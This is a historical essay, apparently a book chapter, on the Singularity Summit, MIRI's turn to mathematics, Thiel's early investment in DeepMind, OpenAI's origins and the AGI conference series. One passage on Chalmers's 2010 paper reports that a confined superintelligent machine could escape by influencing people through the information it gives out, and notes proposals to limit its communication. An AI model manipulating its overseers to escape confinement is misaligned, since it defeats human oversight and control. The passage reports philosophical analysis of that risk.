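The institute noted in its plan that having hosted prestigious speakers made it easier to recruit others, and gave as examples Kurzweil, Douglas Hofstadter, the Google research director Peter Norvig, the psychologist John Tooby and the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spoke as a skeptic, but his name was as useful for recruiting as a believer's.

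Karnofsky told the institute that many impressive people were loosely connected with it, for instance by speaking at the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. He agreed that unfriendly AI was a risk to human existence. But the people best placed to judge the institute's arguments mostly ignored them, and he saw few patents, products or publications. Staff replied that Thiel and Tallinn did endorse them. Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal and had found no one. Because he searched among people near the institute, this was weaker evidence than the staff supposed.

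At the 2012 summit, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker presented his evidence that violence has declined over the centuries and never mentioned the singularity. In 2008 he had said there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Kurzweil spoke next and used Pinker's findings as further support for his own view that health, wealth and happiness are rising exponentially. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, answered questions at the same meeting. None of this was dishonest, but a newcomer could have left thinking that Pinker and Kahneman shared Kurzweil's expectations.

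The New Atlantis' *Gregory Benford on living longer* (2009) reports that when Kurzweil walked on stage at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the master of ceremonies told the audience that Kurzweil was the reason they were all there.

### Dates and dangers

Nick Bostrom, who is now known for warning about AI, spoke at Stanford on AI and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. According to the announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, he would ask whether superintelligence would help to reduce such risks, for example the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. His 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had explained how it might. If people develop nanotechnology first, they have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence. If a well-designed superintelligence comes first, it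 could help them avoid the dangers of nanotechnology and much else. This argument depends on the superintelligence having the right goals, so it can support either haste or caution, depending on how hard one thinks it is to get the goals right.

Yudkowsky devoted his work to that condition. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that stays good for people even as it rewrites itself. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that the main technical question was how to build something that can keep modifying its own code while holding a constant overall goal. In 2007 Yudkowsky gave a talk called "The Challenge of Friendly AI", and in 2011 he gave another on the open problems in Friendly AI.

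In "Three Major Schools of Thought", another 2007 talk, he separated the accounts of Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, and complained that people mixed them together even though their strong forms contradict one another.

Vassar gave the starkest warning, telling Myers that after the singularity people would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world". Two years later, in his letter opening the strategic plan, he wrote that machines with stable, beneficial goals could bring unprecedented well-being. The two statements are compatible, since people could be well off and still powerless, but Forbes readers and donors would have come away with different impressions. Muehlhauser spoke more plainly in 2012, admitting from the stage that general AI was unlikely to serve human goals by default and saying that saving the world depended on new mathematics.

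Azhar described an exuberant audience, certain that enormous changes were coming and would be for the better. After Kurzweil's talk, a man in his sixties stood up and asked whether the two of them would "make it", meaning live long enough to live indefinitely. Kurzweil said that within 25 years medicine would add a year of life for every year that passed, and that they had a very good chance.

Speakers gave widely different dates. Kurzweil kept to 2029 for machines that match people, while others at the 2009 meeting thought 40 to 100 years more likely. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI, had titled his 2007 talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". The condition makes the forecast hard to refute, though the nine years passed without a singularity. Vinge said in 2012 that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, the same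 outer limit he had given in 1993. He now called the event a fact that did not depend on what anyone did, like an avalanche coming down a hill, and saw a good chance that it would be mellow.

At that last meeting, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined forecasts of human-level AI. He and his co-author Kaj Sotala had found that people very often predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years from the time of the forecast, and that experts' dates were much like those of amateurs. These findings are a reason to doubt the method behind the forecasts more than any particular year.

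### The sceptics on stage

The organisers did invite critics. At Stanford the writer and environmentalist Bill McKibben, appearing from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image, argued for being "good enough". In his book *Enough* (2003) he had argued that effort, mortality and limits give human lives their meaning, so people would lose more than they gained by engineering them away, and that a society can decide to stop. These claims do not depend on whether Kurzweil's dates are right. Kurzweil had replied in *The Singularity Is Near* that being human means going beyond limits, and that only a worldwide totalitarian government could halt progress across so many fields. The second reply addresses whether progress can be stopped but leaves open whether it should be, which was McKibben's point.

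Hofstadter titled his talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario", and the question he announced was how likely computers were to eclipse or absorb humanity. He took the question seriously, and in April 2000 had organised a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, with Kurzweil and Moravec among the speakers. Kurzweil later recalled a Stanford conference on his forecast, which may well be this one, though that would not confirm his account of what the audience concluded. The quality of the case troubled Hofstadter. He later told American Scientist that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books blended good ideas and rubbish so thoroughly that he could not easily separate them. Kurzweil, who had already given a talk on the day of Hofstadter's, returned to the stage for a follow-up.

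John Horgan, a science journalist, debated Kurzweil in 2008 alongside Glenn Zorpette of IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers. That June the magazine had published a special report on the singularity with essays by Horgan and Zorpette. Horgan wrote that nobody was close to copying a mind, because neuroscientists did not know how the activity of neurons encodes thoughts and memories, and that hope for the singularity resembled religious faith. Geraci found that most contributors to the report accepted that a computer could in principle equal the brain but thought this was centuries away. Kurzweil replied that such critics think linearly about exponential progress.

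That answer works against someone who assumes the field will keep advancing at its past speed. It works less well against Horgan, who doubted that anyone knew what had to be measured, because faster scanners and cheaper computers do not supply a theory of how the brain works. But his objection applies only to building machine intelligence by studying the brain, which is not how the later language models were built.

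Other doubters spoke at the Summit. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2007 that the singularity would be a period rather than an event. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes a 2010 debate between the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and the biologist Dennis Bray on whether people would soon be able to emulate living systems. In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen disputed the premise that progress was accelerating, and then debated it with Vassar. Cowen thought that the American economy had used up its easiest gains, such as cheap land and mass schooling, and had been slowing since the 1970s. Thiel, one of the Summit's founders, had said something similar there in 2009. He described the financial crisis as fundamentally a crisis of technology, because all credit is a claim on future growth and the growth had not come. He therefore doubted another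 founder's claim that progress was speeding up.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had written her doctorate under Hofstadter, spoke in 2012 on "AI and the Barrier of Meaning". The phrase comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who had wondered when AI would break through that barrier. Mitchell argued that the successful programs of the day did not understand what they processed. In her view, understanding depends on flexible concepts and on seeing how one situation is like another, which more data and computing power alone would not provide. Her objection was better aimed than Horgan's because it applied to any method. Norvig spoke at the same summit about making use of the flood of data, and he had argued elsewhere that simple methods with a great deal of data often beat clever ones with little. His side has proved closer to right about what data can do. People still dispute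 whether the resulting systems understand anything, partly because it is hard to turn Mitchell's barrier into a test.

In his report on the 2012 meeting, Azhar wrote that if the singularity changes everything, nobody can know that health and wealth will keep rising after it. At the party that evening, he asked Kurzweil whether the trends would continue. Kurzweil said they would and, when pressed, agreed that this was a prediction.

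Even the sceptics who spoke at the Summit were a selected group, because they thought the idea worth arguing about. Critics with no interest in the subject did not come. Myers had to go outside the Summit to find Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, who told her that human-level AI was nowhere close and that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity.

### Chalmers's talk and what became of it

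David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, gave a talk called "Simulation and the singularity" in New York in October 2009. A generally unsympathetic blogger for The New Atlantis, a magazine that often criticises transhumanism, thought it was by far the best talk of the day because it directly addressed whether the singularity will happen, though he liked Chalmers's remarks on ethics less.

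The talk grew into "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", which the Journal of Consciousness Studies published in 2010. Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that a critic could see which step to reject. He called a machine of at least human-level intelligence AI, one more intelligent than any person AI+, and one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse AI++. The argument then has three premises:

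1. There will be AI before long, barring defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, barring defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, barring defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++, barring defeaters, meaning anything that might stop the process, such as a war, a disaster, or a decision by people or machines not to continue. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, and "soon after" to mean within decades in the second premise and within years in the third.

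Chalmers offered two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. The second premise holds if people reach AI by a method they can improve, such as programming, rather than one they can't, such as ordinary childbirth. The third premise, on which the explosion depends, requires what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each increase in intelligence leads to a smaller one, the sequence can continue forever without intelligence rising very far.

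Chalmers was much more cautious than Kurzweil about timing. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. He thought the main obstacle was software rather than hardware.

He also considered raising AI systems in a simulated world and watching how they turn out before letting them into this one, which explains the title of his talk. He concluded that no useful confinement could be perfect, because people have to let information out to learn anything from the machines, and a sufficiently intelligent machine can influence people through that information. Vinge's prisoner had escaped in much the same way, by giving helpful advice.

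In 2012 the journal published more than twenty commentaries and a long reply from Chalmers. Carl Shulman and Bostrom criticised the argument from evolution. They pointed out that any beings who ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, so its appearance on Earth does not rule out that it is extremely rare and needed enormous luck. The philosopher Jesse Prinz attacked the clause about defeaters, arguing that humanity was likely to destroy itself first. Robin Hanson accepted that powerful machines might come into conflict with people, but thought that this resembled older conflicts between generations and did not need special remedies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy addressed the problem of confinement by proposing rules to limit what a machine could communicate.

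The exchange met all three tests of influence better than anything else the Summit produced. The talk came before the paper. Chalmers wrote in a note to the paper that such ideas had interested him since he was a student and that he had first heard of the singularity in 1997, but that the invitation to the Summit spurred him to think further. He thanked Vassar, among others. MIRI credits Vassar with the connection in its newsletter and says that Chalmers's two papers introduced the topic to mainstream philosophers. The two accounts agree, and Chalmers had no conference to promote. He might eventually have written about the singularity without the invitation, but nothing suggests that he would have done so in 2010.

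The literature that followed was less independent of the Summit than the journal's name suggests. Kurzweil, Goertzel, Hanson, Bostrom, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who all contributed commentaries, had spoken at the conference. Prinz, Daniel Dennett and several others had not been involved in singularity conferences, and it was new for philosophers from outside to dispute the premises of such conferences in print.

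### The sale

Singularity University, which took its name and outlook from Kurzweil, approached the institute in late 2011. The two announced the sale on 6 December 2012. Singularity University (2012) said it had acquired the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would continue under another name and help produce the Summit in some later years.

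Kurzweil was a founder of the Summit and also co-founder and chancellor of Singularity University, which bought it. The university's other founder, Peter Diamandis, ran the X Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for feats of technology, and had spoken at the 2008 Summit. They had opened the university in 2009 in a NASA research park in California. According to Geraci, Google and several entrepreneurs paid for the start. By 2012 its corporate partners included Cisco, GE, Genentech, Nokia and Google.

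Singularity University, which had never been a conventional university, taught a nine-week summer course for graduates and ten-day courses for executives. The summer course drew more than 1,200 applicants for its first 40 places. Students read Kurzweil's books. Geraci concluded that teachers and participants assumed a company's success would depend on anticipating the changes Kurzweil described. In van Lente's terms, this is a clear case of a promise turning into a requirement, since the university was selling managers a way to keep up with those changes.

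Neither the university's announcement nor the institute's newsletter gave the price. The newsletter called the proceeds "a sizable chunk of funding" and compared the sale to a founder's successful exit from a start-up. Most of the money went into a special fund for researchers on friendly AI, and the institute kept asking donors to cover its daily costs. It had just raised $93,000 of a $115,000 winter target, so even a modest sum would have mattered.

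Muehlhauser said one reason for the sale was confusion over the word "singularity", whose meaning had broadened since 2000, when the institute took the name to study self-improving AI. It now covered life extension, 3D printing and business strategy, as the Summit's programmes showed. The sale also removed a label that did the institute little good with academic researchers.

### The turn to mathematics

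The institute decided to concentrate on research before it received the offer. In August 2011 it put solving open problems in friendly AI first in its strategy, and hoped that publications would improve its credibility, which Karnofsky had criticized as weak. The sale helped to pay for the change, and when Muehlhauser announced it he said he was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became one of MIRI's largest funders, says the institute shifted its main focus to highly theoretical technical work in 2013, after years of writing for the public, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting the Summit.

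An early example of this work, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, addresses a difficulty in the question that the staff had put to Karnofsky. Suppose that a machine will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor will also act on the basis of proofs, so the first machine has to trust those proofs. If both use the same axioms, the first machine must prove that whatever its own axioms prove is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out for a consistent system. It shows that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable here, it is true", then it can already prove the statement. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. The machine can safely approve a successor with weaker axioms, but after enough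 generations the axioms become too weak to support much reasoning.

The problem is real and precise, and the institute had produced little work of that kind while it was running conferences. The problem's relevance to actual AI was less clear, because the systems that companies later built are trained networks that do not choose their actions by proving theorems. A solution would not have applied to them directly. MIRI argued that nobody could expect to control an advanced machine without first understanding the idealised case.

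According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI cut back its public outreach in these years. It resumed outreach a decade later, when it no longer owned the Singularity Summit. In 2023 Yudkowsky was campaigning publicly for a halt to advanced AI development, and in 2024 MIRI set up a team to work on how governments might regulate it.

### Singularity University after 2012

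The university planned to expand the Summit around its own courses, so that AI and robotics would share the programme with energy, biotechnology, medicine, networks, nanotechnology and entrepreneurship. The Summit's focus on AI had been diluted since 2008, and this plan made the change official. MIRI's archive of talks ends with 2012. The university then held its own summits in several countries, including one in Budapest in November 2013, which presented technology mainly as a business opportunity.

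In 2013 Singularity University finished converting from a nonprofit to a benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Executive courses and corporate clients became central to its income, while the summer course depended on gifts. In 2015 Google promised $3 million over two years so that students could attend it free.

In 2010 Geraci treated the university as the most dramatic proof of how powerful Kurzweil's ideas had become. Google's money and NASA's premises show that the ideas had respectable supporters, but not that those supporters believed in a singularity in 2045. A company can pay for a course on robotics without any view on whether minds will one day run on computers. Press criticism later shifted from the doctrine to the management. In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported allegations of sexual misconduct by a teacher,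 theft by an executive, and discrimination.

The company now operates as Singularity Group. Diamandis had promised in its first years that it would give executives a "forward looking radar" for the next five to ten years, a much shorter period than Kurzweil's curve covered. The researchers trying to build general AI, and the people worried about their work, had by then moved to other meetings.

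## DeepMind's first investment and the donors met at futurist events

The most important result credited to the Singularity Summit is that two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met Peter Thiel there. They had come from London to speak at the August 2010 Summit in San Francisco, and Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, became the first major investor in their AI company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Two years later its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and Hassabis has since shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins.

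### How the founders reached Thiel

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before he earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. There he met Legg, a New Zealander whose doctorate was on machine superintelligence. They brought in Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family, as the third founder.

Legg had the contacts in the singularity community. In 2008 the Singularity Institute's Canadian sister organisation gave him a $10,000 prize for his work. He later took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book Review* summary of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind.

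The New York Times had told a similar story in December 2023. It reported that Yudkowsky got the two men their speaking slots, which came with an invitation to a party at Thiel's home. Business Insider India's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) retells the Times's account of the party. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and knew that he loved chess. He told Thiel that the bishop and the knight have the same value but that the best players understand their different strengths. Thiel agreed to see the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

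Hassabis had already given his own account in October 2018 in *Far from being just a game, chess has always been a part of me*, the introduction to a book about DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. He recalls trying to get a meeting with "a well-known Silicon Valley venture capitalist". After many requests, the founders got an invitation to speak at an AI conference where they could meet him briefly, as could hundreds of other people with business ideas. Hassabis therefore talked to him about chess instead of the company, and the investor gave them a full meeting the next day. Hassabis does not name Thiel, Yudkowsky or the Summit.

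These versions are mostly compatible. Hassabis dates the search for a meeting to 2009, and a year of preparation would end around August 2010. Thiel could easily have invited a conference's speakers to his house.

Accounts differ more on Yudkowsky's role. Keach Hagey, a journalist who wrote a biography of Sam Altman, gives him the largest one. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, argues that Yudkowsky not only made the introduction to Thiel but also shaped Thiel's early AI investments and inspired one of DeepMind's founders. Mallaby and the Times credit him with the introduction. Hassabis's account leaves him out, perhaps only because it appeared in a book for chess players that had no room for him. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "helped deepmind get funded". Altman was not one of DeepMind's founders,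 so he was repeating what people in the industry believed, but he did so ten months before the Times published its version.

Hassabis seems to be the only source for the chess conversation. He told it to the Times, wrote it down himself, and was Mallaby's main subject, so the agreement between these accounts isn't independent confirmation. The introduction has somewhat better support, since Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in June 2026 that he had interviewed a hundred people inside the AI industry.

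It is also unclear who at Founders Fund made the decision. In a 2017 talk quoted by Business Insider India, Hassabis said that Thiel decided to invest during their first meeting. According to a summary by Shortform (2026), Mallaby gives the main role to Thiel's partner Luke Nosek, who championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel did not want his partners to vote on deals, because he believed that voting would eliminate the strange bets that bring in most of a fund's profit. Both accounts could be true if Thiel said yes and Nosek took the company on. Nosek joined DeepMind's board and, in Mallaby's telling, came back from every meeting in London "buzzing with excitement". The Summit led to the meeting with Thiel but had less to do with the commitment that followed.

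### What Founders Fund bought

Mallaby puts the first deal at $2 million, and the Times at £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. The difference is probably due to rounding. Thiel had wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis persuaded him that there were good reasons to stay in London.

As the sums grew, Founders Fund became harder to persuade. Mallaby told Ferriss that the other partners wanted to know whether there would be a product. Hassabis thought that anyone who asked this had not understood artificial general intelligence, since it would change every product. Nosek kept promising him support, but in the third round, series C, Founders Fund withdrew at the last minute from leading the investment and only contributed to it. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's book posted on the forum LessWrong, says that Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012 because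 DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012. Both reports could be true if Thiel lost interest but his firm still put in some money.

A return that DeepMind filed with Companies House, the British company register, lists the shareholdings at the time of the sale to Google in January 2014. Pulse, a Nigerian news site, reprinted Business Insider's analysis of the return. The table adds each holder's percentage, and the figure for other shareholders is the remainder.

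| Shareholder | Shares | Percentage of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4 |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3 |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5 |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1 |
| All others | 6,358,011 | 38.8 |
| Total | 16,406,358 | 100 |

The article's opening claim that Thiel's firm owned more shares than all three founders is true only of each founder separately. Together they held 5,039,683 shares, or about 31 per cent. A DeepMind spokesperson said the founders always held a majority on the board, so the largest shareholder could not have told them what to build.

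At the reported price of $600 million, the Founders Fund stake was worth about $164 million. Mallaby gives a price of $650 million, which would make the stake worth about $178 million, and City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* implies a value of about £109 million. Dividing any of these values by the first $2.25 million would exaggerate the return, because Founders Fund also invested in later rounds.

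Founders Fund's hesitation helped lead to DeepMind's sale to Google. By then Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California and hated it, according to Millicosm. Musk, who had built PayPal with Thiel, bragged about his small holding in DeepMind to Larry Page of Google, which drew Google's attention to the company. Facebook offered more money, but according to the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Mallaby estimates that Google then spent close to $10 billion on DeepMind's research over ten years, thousands of times the first investment.

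### Tallinn's smaller part

People often name Jaan Tallinn, along with Thiel, as one of the company's original backers. The forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* did so in a sentence that Tallinn, in a reply, called "moderately misleading". He had taken no part in the first round. His investment fund joined in series B and series C and ended up with about 1 per cent, and the post was then corrected. One per cent of $600 million is $6 million, a small fraction of what Thiel's firm received.

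Tallinn also came to the subject outside conferences, by reading Yudkowsky's essays online in 2009 and asking to meet him. He began giving money to the Singularity Institute, and later said he invested in AI companies partly to press them about safety. If events played any part in his DeepMind investment, they did so after he was already interested in the subject.

### The dinner of December 2010

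Four months after the Summit, the Thiel Foundation held an evening event in San Francisco called Breakthrough Philanthropy. Eight organisations pitched to about 200 guests, many of whom had become rich in technology. The organisations included the Singularity Institute; the SENS Foundation, which worked on reversing ageing; and the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to found self-governing settlements at sea.

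Thiel was already funding much of this. In 2006 he had pledged $3.5 million to research on ageing that Aubrey de Grey, later a founder of SENS, was promoting, and in 2008 he had given the Seasteading Institute $500,000. The dinner was meant to find other donors. No known record ties a particular gift to the evening, so what the eight received from it is unknown.

That winter, Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000. Supporters had given the full amount by January 2011, which brought the institute $250,000 for the year. The institute ran the appeal online, where its readers already were, and the few weeks between the dinner and the donations don't show that one led to the other.

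Thiel's own gifts to the institute are better known, though the record by year has gaps. In 2006 he offered $100,000 to match other people's donations, and in 2007 he put up half of a $400,000 matching fund. Matching offers set a maximum, which donors do not always reach. Karnofsky's notes list about $250,000 for 2010. MIRI eventually listed Thiel's lifetime giving at about $1.6 million.

Over about a decade, Thiel gave less to the people who worried about superintelligence than his firm, Founders Fund, put into its first investment in DeepMind, which wanted to build it. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a venture fund expects its money back and a donor doesn't. Yudkowsky and Hassabis also did not regard themselves as opponents then, and Legg took the dangers seriously. But it does show that Hassabis could raise more money from Thiel than Yudkowsky could.

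Thiel co-founded the Summit, so the event cannot have converted him. It contributed by bringing to his house two people he had not agreed to meet before.

### Would DeepMind have found the money anyway?

The founders intended to build general AI before they went to San Francisco. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis had been determined to build superintelligence since he was about 17. *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, by the Summit sceptic Hofstadter, convinced him in his late teens that computers would one day do whatever the human brain can.

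In December 2009, Legg wrote on his blog that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AI in about 2025. He has since said that one of Kurzweil's books first persuaded him, so the singularity literature had influenced one of DeepMind's founders long before the conference.

Hassabis, by contrast, "was never part of the Singularity crowd", Mallaby writes in a passage that the LessWrong *Book review* quotes. Hassabis has since picked up its vocabulary. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote in a memo that Hassabis "has described us as standing in the foothills of the singularity". ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* quotes the memo, which was about Hassabis's change of role. In August 2026 he gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Semafor's *Google DeepMind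 boss steps down* (2026) reports.

The evidence for the meeting is good, and the timing fits. The speaking slots came before the investment, and the share register proves that Founders Fund invested. Hassabis confirms that the invitation to speak got them to the investor, and he had no reason to flatter a conference he did not name. Testimony supports Yudkowsky's introduction, but no email or letter from the time has been published.

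It is harder to say what the founders would have done without the Summit. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a question posted on a forum for effective altruists, lists the event among the things that enabled DeepMind to pitch its biggest investor, and asks what would have happened without such help. The best evidence that the Summit mattered is Hassabis's account that his "many requests" for a meeting with Thiel failed until he had a place on the programme. He also says that Thiel had never before invested outside the United States, so further requests from three unknown people in London would probably have failed too.

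However, many requests to one investor don't show that many investors refused. No known account names an investor who turned DeepMind down before August 2010. Mallaby treats London's venture capitalists as hopeless for such a company, and he may well be right, but an example would make his claim more convincing.

DeepMind's founders could also have reached Thiel in other ways. People around the Singularity Institute already knew Legg's work, and Yudkowsky knew Thiel well enough to make the introduction at any time of year. The sum was small enough for a few wealthy individuals to put up, and Tallinn, who had been talking to Yudkowsky since 2009, did invest later. Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, also bought into DeepMind and had no known connection with singularity meetings. But it invested after Thiel, so its investment doesn't show that it would have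 been willing to go first.

The founders would therefore probably have started DeepMind without the Summit, perhaps a year later or with less money, but they might not have found such a patient investor. Some partners at Founders Fund asked about a product, as any ordinary fund would have done at the first meeting. Thiel liked the idea partly because it was unfashionable, and his money allowed DeepMind to spend its first years teaching programs to play old Atari games. A more conventional backer might have pushed Hassabis towards something he could sell.

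### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Hagey argues that Thiel's conversations with Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress helped inspire OpenAI, which Altman, Musk and others founded in December 2015. She also credits Thiel's complaint that technology had stagnated with pushing Altman towards "hard tech", including AI, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups.

Thiel had the opportunity. Y Combinator made him a part-time partner in March 2015, and he was among those who pledged money to OpenAI at its launch. There is also good evidence that Google's position troubled Altman. By May 2015, Google had owned DeepMind for over a year. On 25 May, Altman emailed Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project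 for AI". The email came out in court proceedings between Musk and Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it.

Altman's email to Musk does not mention Thiel or DeepMind, so it fits other accounts as well as it fits Hagey's. Musk had his own quarrel with DeepMind. He had tried to buy the company in 2014 but lost to Google. He then sat on a board meant to oversee the safety of DeepMind's work, and attended one of its meetings at his rocket company, SpaceX, with the investor Reid Hoffman. Both men later backed OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that they had used what they heard about his plans to double-cross him.

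In February and March 2015, Altman published two blog posts on machine intelligence, in which he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky and MIRI's Muehlhauser but not Thiel. Dated acknowledgements are better evidence of influence than recollections of private talks, and these suggest that people around the Singularity Institute influenced Altman more than Thiel, its richest donor, did. In the same 2023 tweet about DeepMind, Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start openai". He was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted AI development to stop, so the word "critical" shouldn't be taken too literally.

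Hagey's claim that Thiel influenced Altman is therefore plausible if he was one influence among several, but the evidence for the influence of Musk, and of Altman's own reading, is at least as good. The link back to the Summit is weaker still, because it requires DeepMind to have been essential to Altman's worry. Google had started its own deep learning team, Google Brain, in 2011 and hired Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, in 2013, so Altman could have sent the same email about Google if DeepMind had not existed. Musk would have had less reason to reply with enthusiasm, since he would have had no failed bid to resent, and it is hard to guess how much of OpenAI depended on his enthusiasm.

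## The Artificial General Intelligence conference series, 2006 to 2026

On 20 and 21 May 2006, a week after the first Singularity Summit, Ben Goertzel held a small workshop for researchers on artificial general intelligence in Bethesda, Maryland. Goertzel, a mathematician by training, had run an AI start-up called Webmind, which collapsed in 2001. Many participants were trying to build general systems themselves, so they talked mostly about designs. Goertzel and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, published the workshop papers in 2007. The first annual conference took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008, and the nineteenth in San Francisco in July 2026.

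### Why a separate venue

Goertzel had been unhappy with mainstream AI since his student days. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he tells the podcaster Liron Shapira that the field was then "very boring" and stuck on hand-written rules, so he took his degrees in mathematics. By 2006 the rules had mostly gone, but researchers still preferred single tasks, partly because they could score their progress on them. A half-built design for a whole mind had no such score, so reviewers at large AI conferences had little to judge it by.

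Wang and Goertzel opened the 2007 volume with objections they kept hearing from colleagues, who said that general intelligence was impossible, that it was too early to try, that a special-purpose system would always do better, and that the whole subject was hype. Wang and Goertzel accepted much of the third objection. A general system might well do worse than a special-purpose one on the task the latter was built for, but it could cope with problems its designers had not foreseen.

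They also thought they were returning to AI's original purpose. VKTR's events notice *AGI Conference San Francisco 2026* still describes the series as a forum for "the original goal of the AI field".

The mainstream was less hostile than this suggests. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American professional body, sponsored the first four conferences, and its magazine ran a special issue on human-level intelligence in the same summer as the Bethesda workshop. The new series mainly offered reviewers who already accepted that the goal made sense. That helped authors with unfinished designs, but such reviewers may also be slower to ask whether a design works.

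The conference developed the usual institutions of an academic field. Its proceedings were peer-reviewed from the start, and Springer has published them since 2011. Wang began editing a journal in December 2009, and the organisers registered the AGI Society as a nonprofit in 2011. The conference met in Arlington in 2009, where researchers polled attendees about timelines for human-level AI, and later in Lugano, at Google's headquarters, and in Oxford, Beijing and a dozen other places.

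The series kept its ties to the singularity community. Kurzweil sponsored the four conferences from 2009 to 2012, and one of the prizes is named after him. Bostrom's institute also sponsored the Oxford meeting, and the Singularity Institute had paid for some of Goertzel's early work.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland was the first person known to have used the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Foresight Institute's fifth nanotechnology conference in 1997, to mean systems that rival the brain and can do any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. He warned that such systems and self-replicating factories would destabilise relations between equally strong countries, because each could multiply its arsenal quickly and cheaply and would fear acting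 too late. He said both technologies might arrive in the first few decades of the twenty-first century.

Hardly anyone noticed this earlier use of the phrase, and Goertzel's circle arrived at it independently. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him at Webmind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Goertzel says he didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. One was "strong AI", which Kurzweil was using. It implied that existing systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Wang would have preferred "general artificial intelligence", but the initials would have been GAI.

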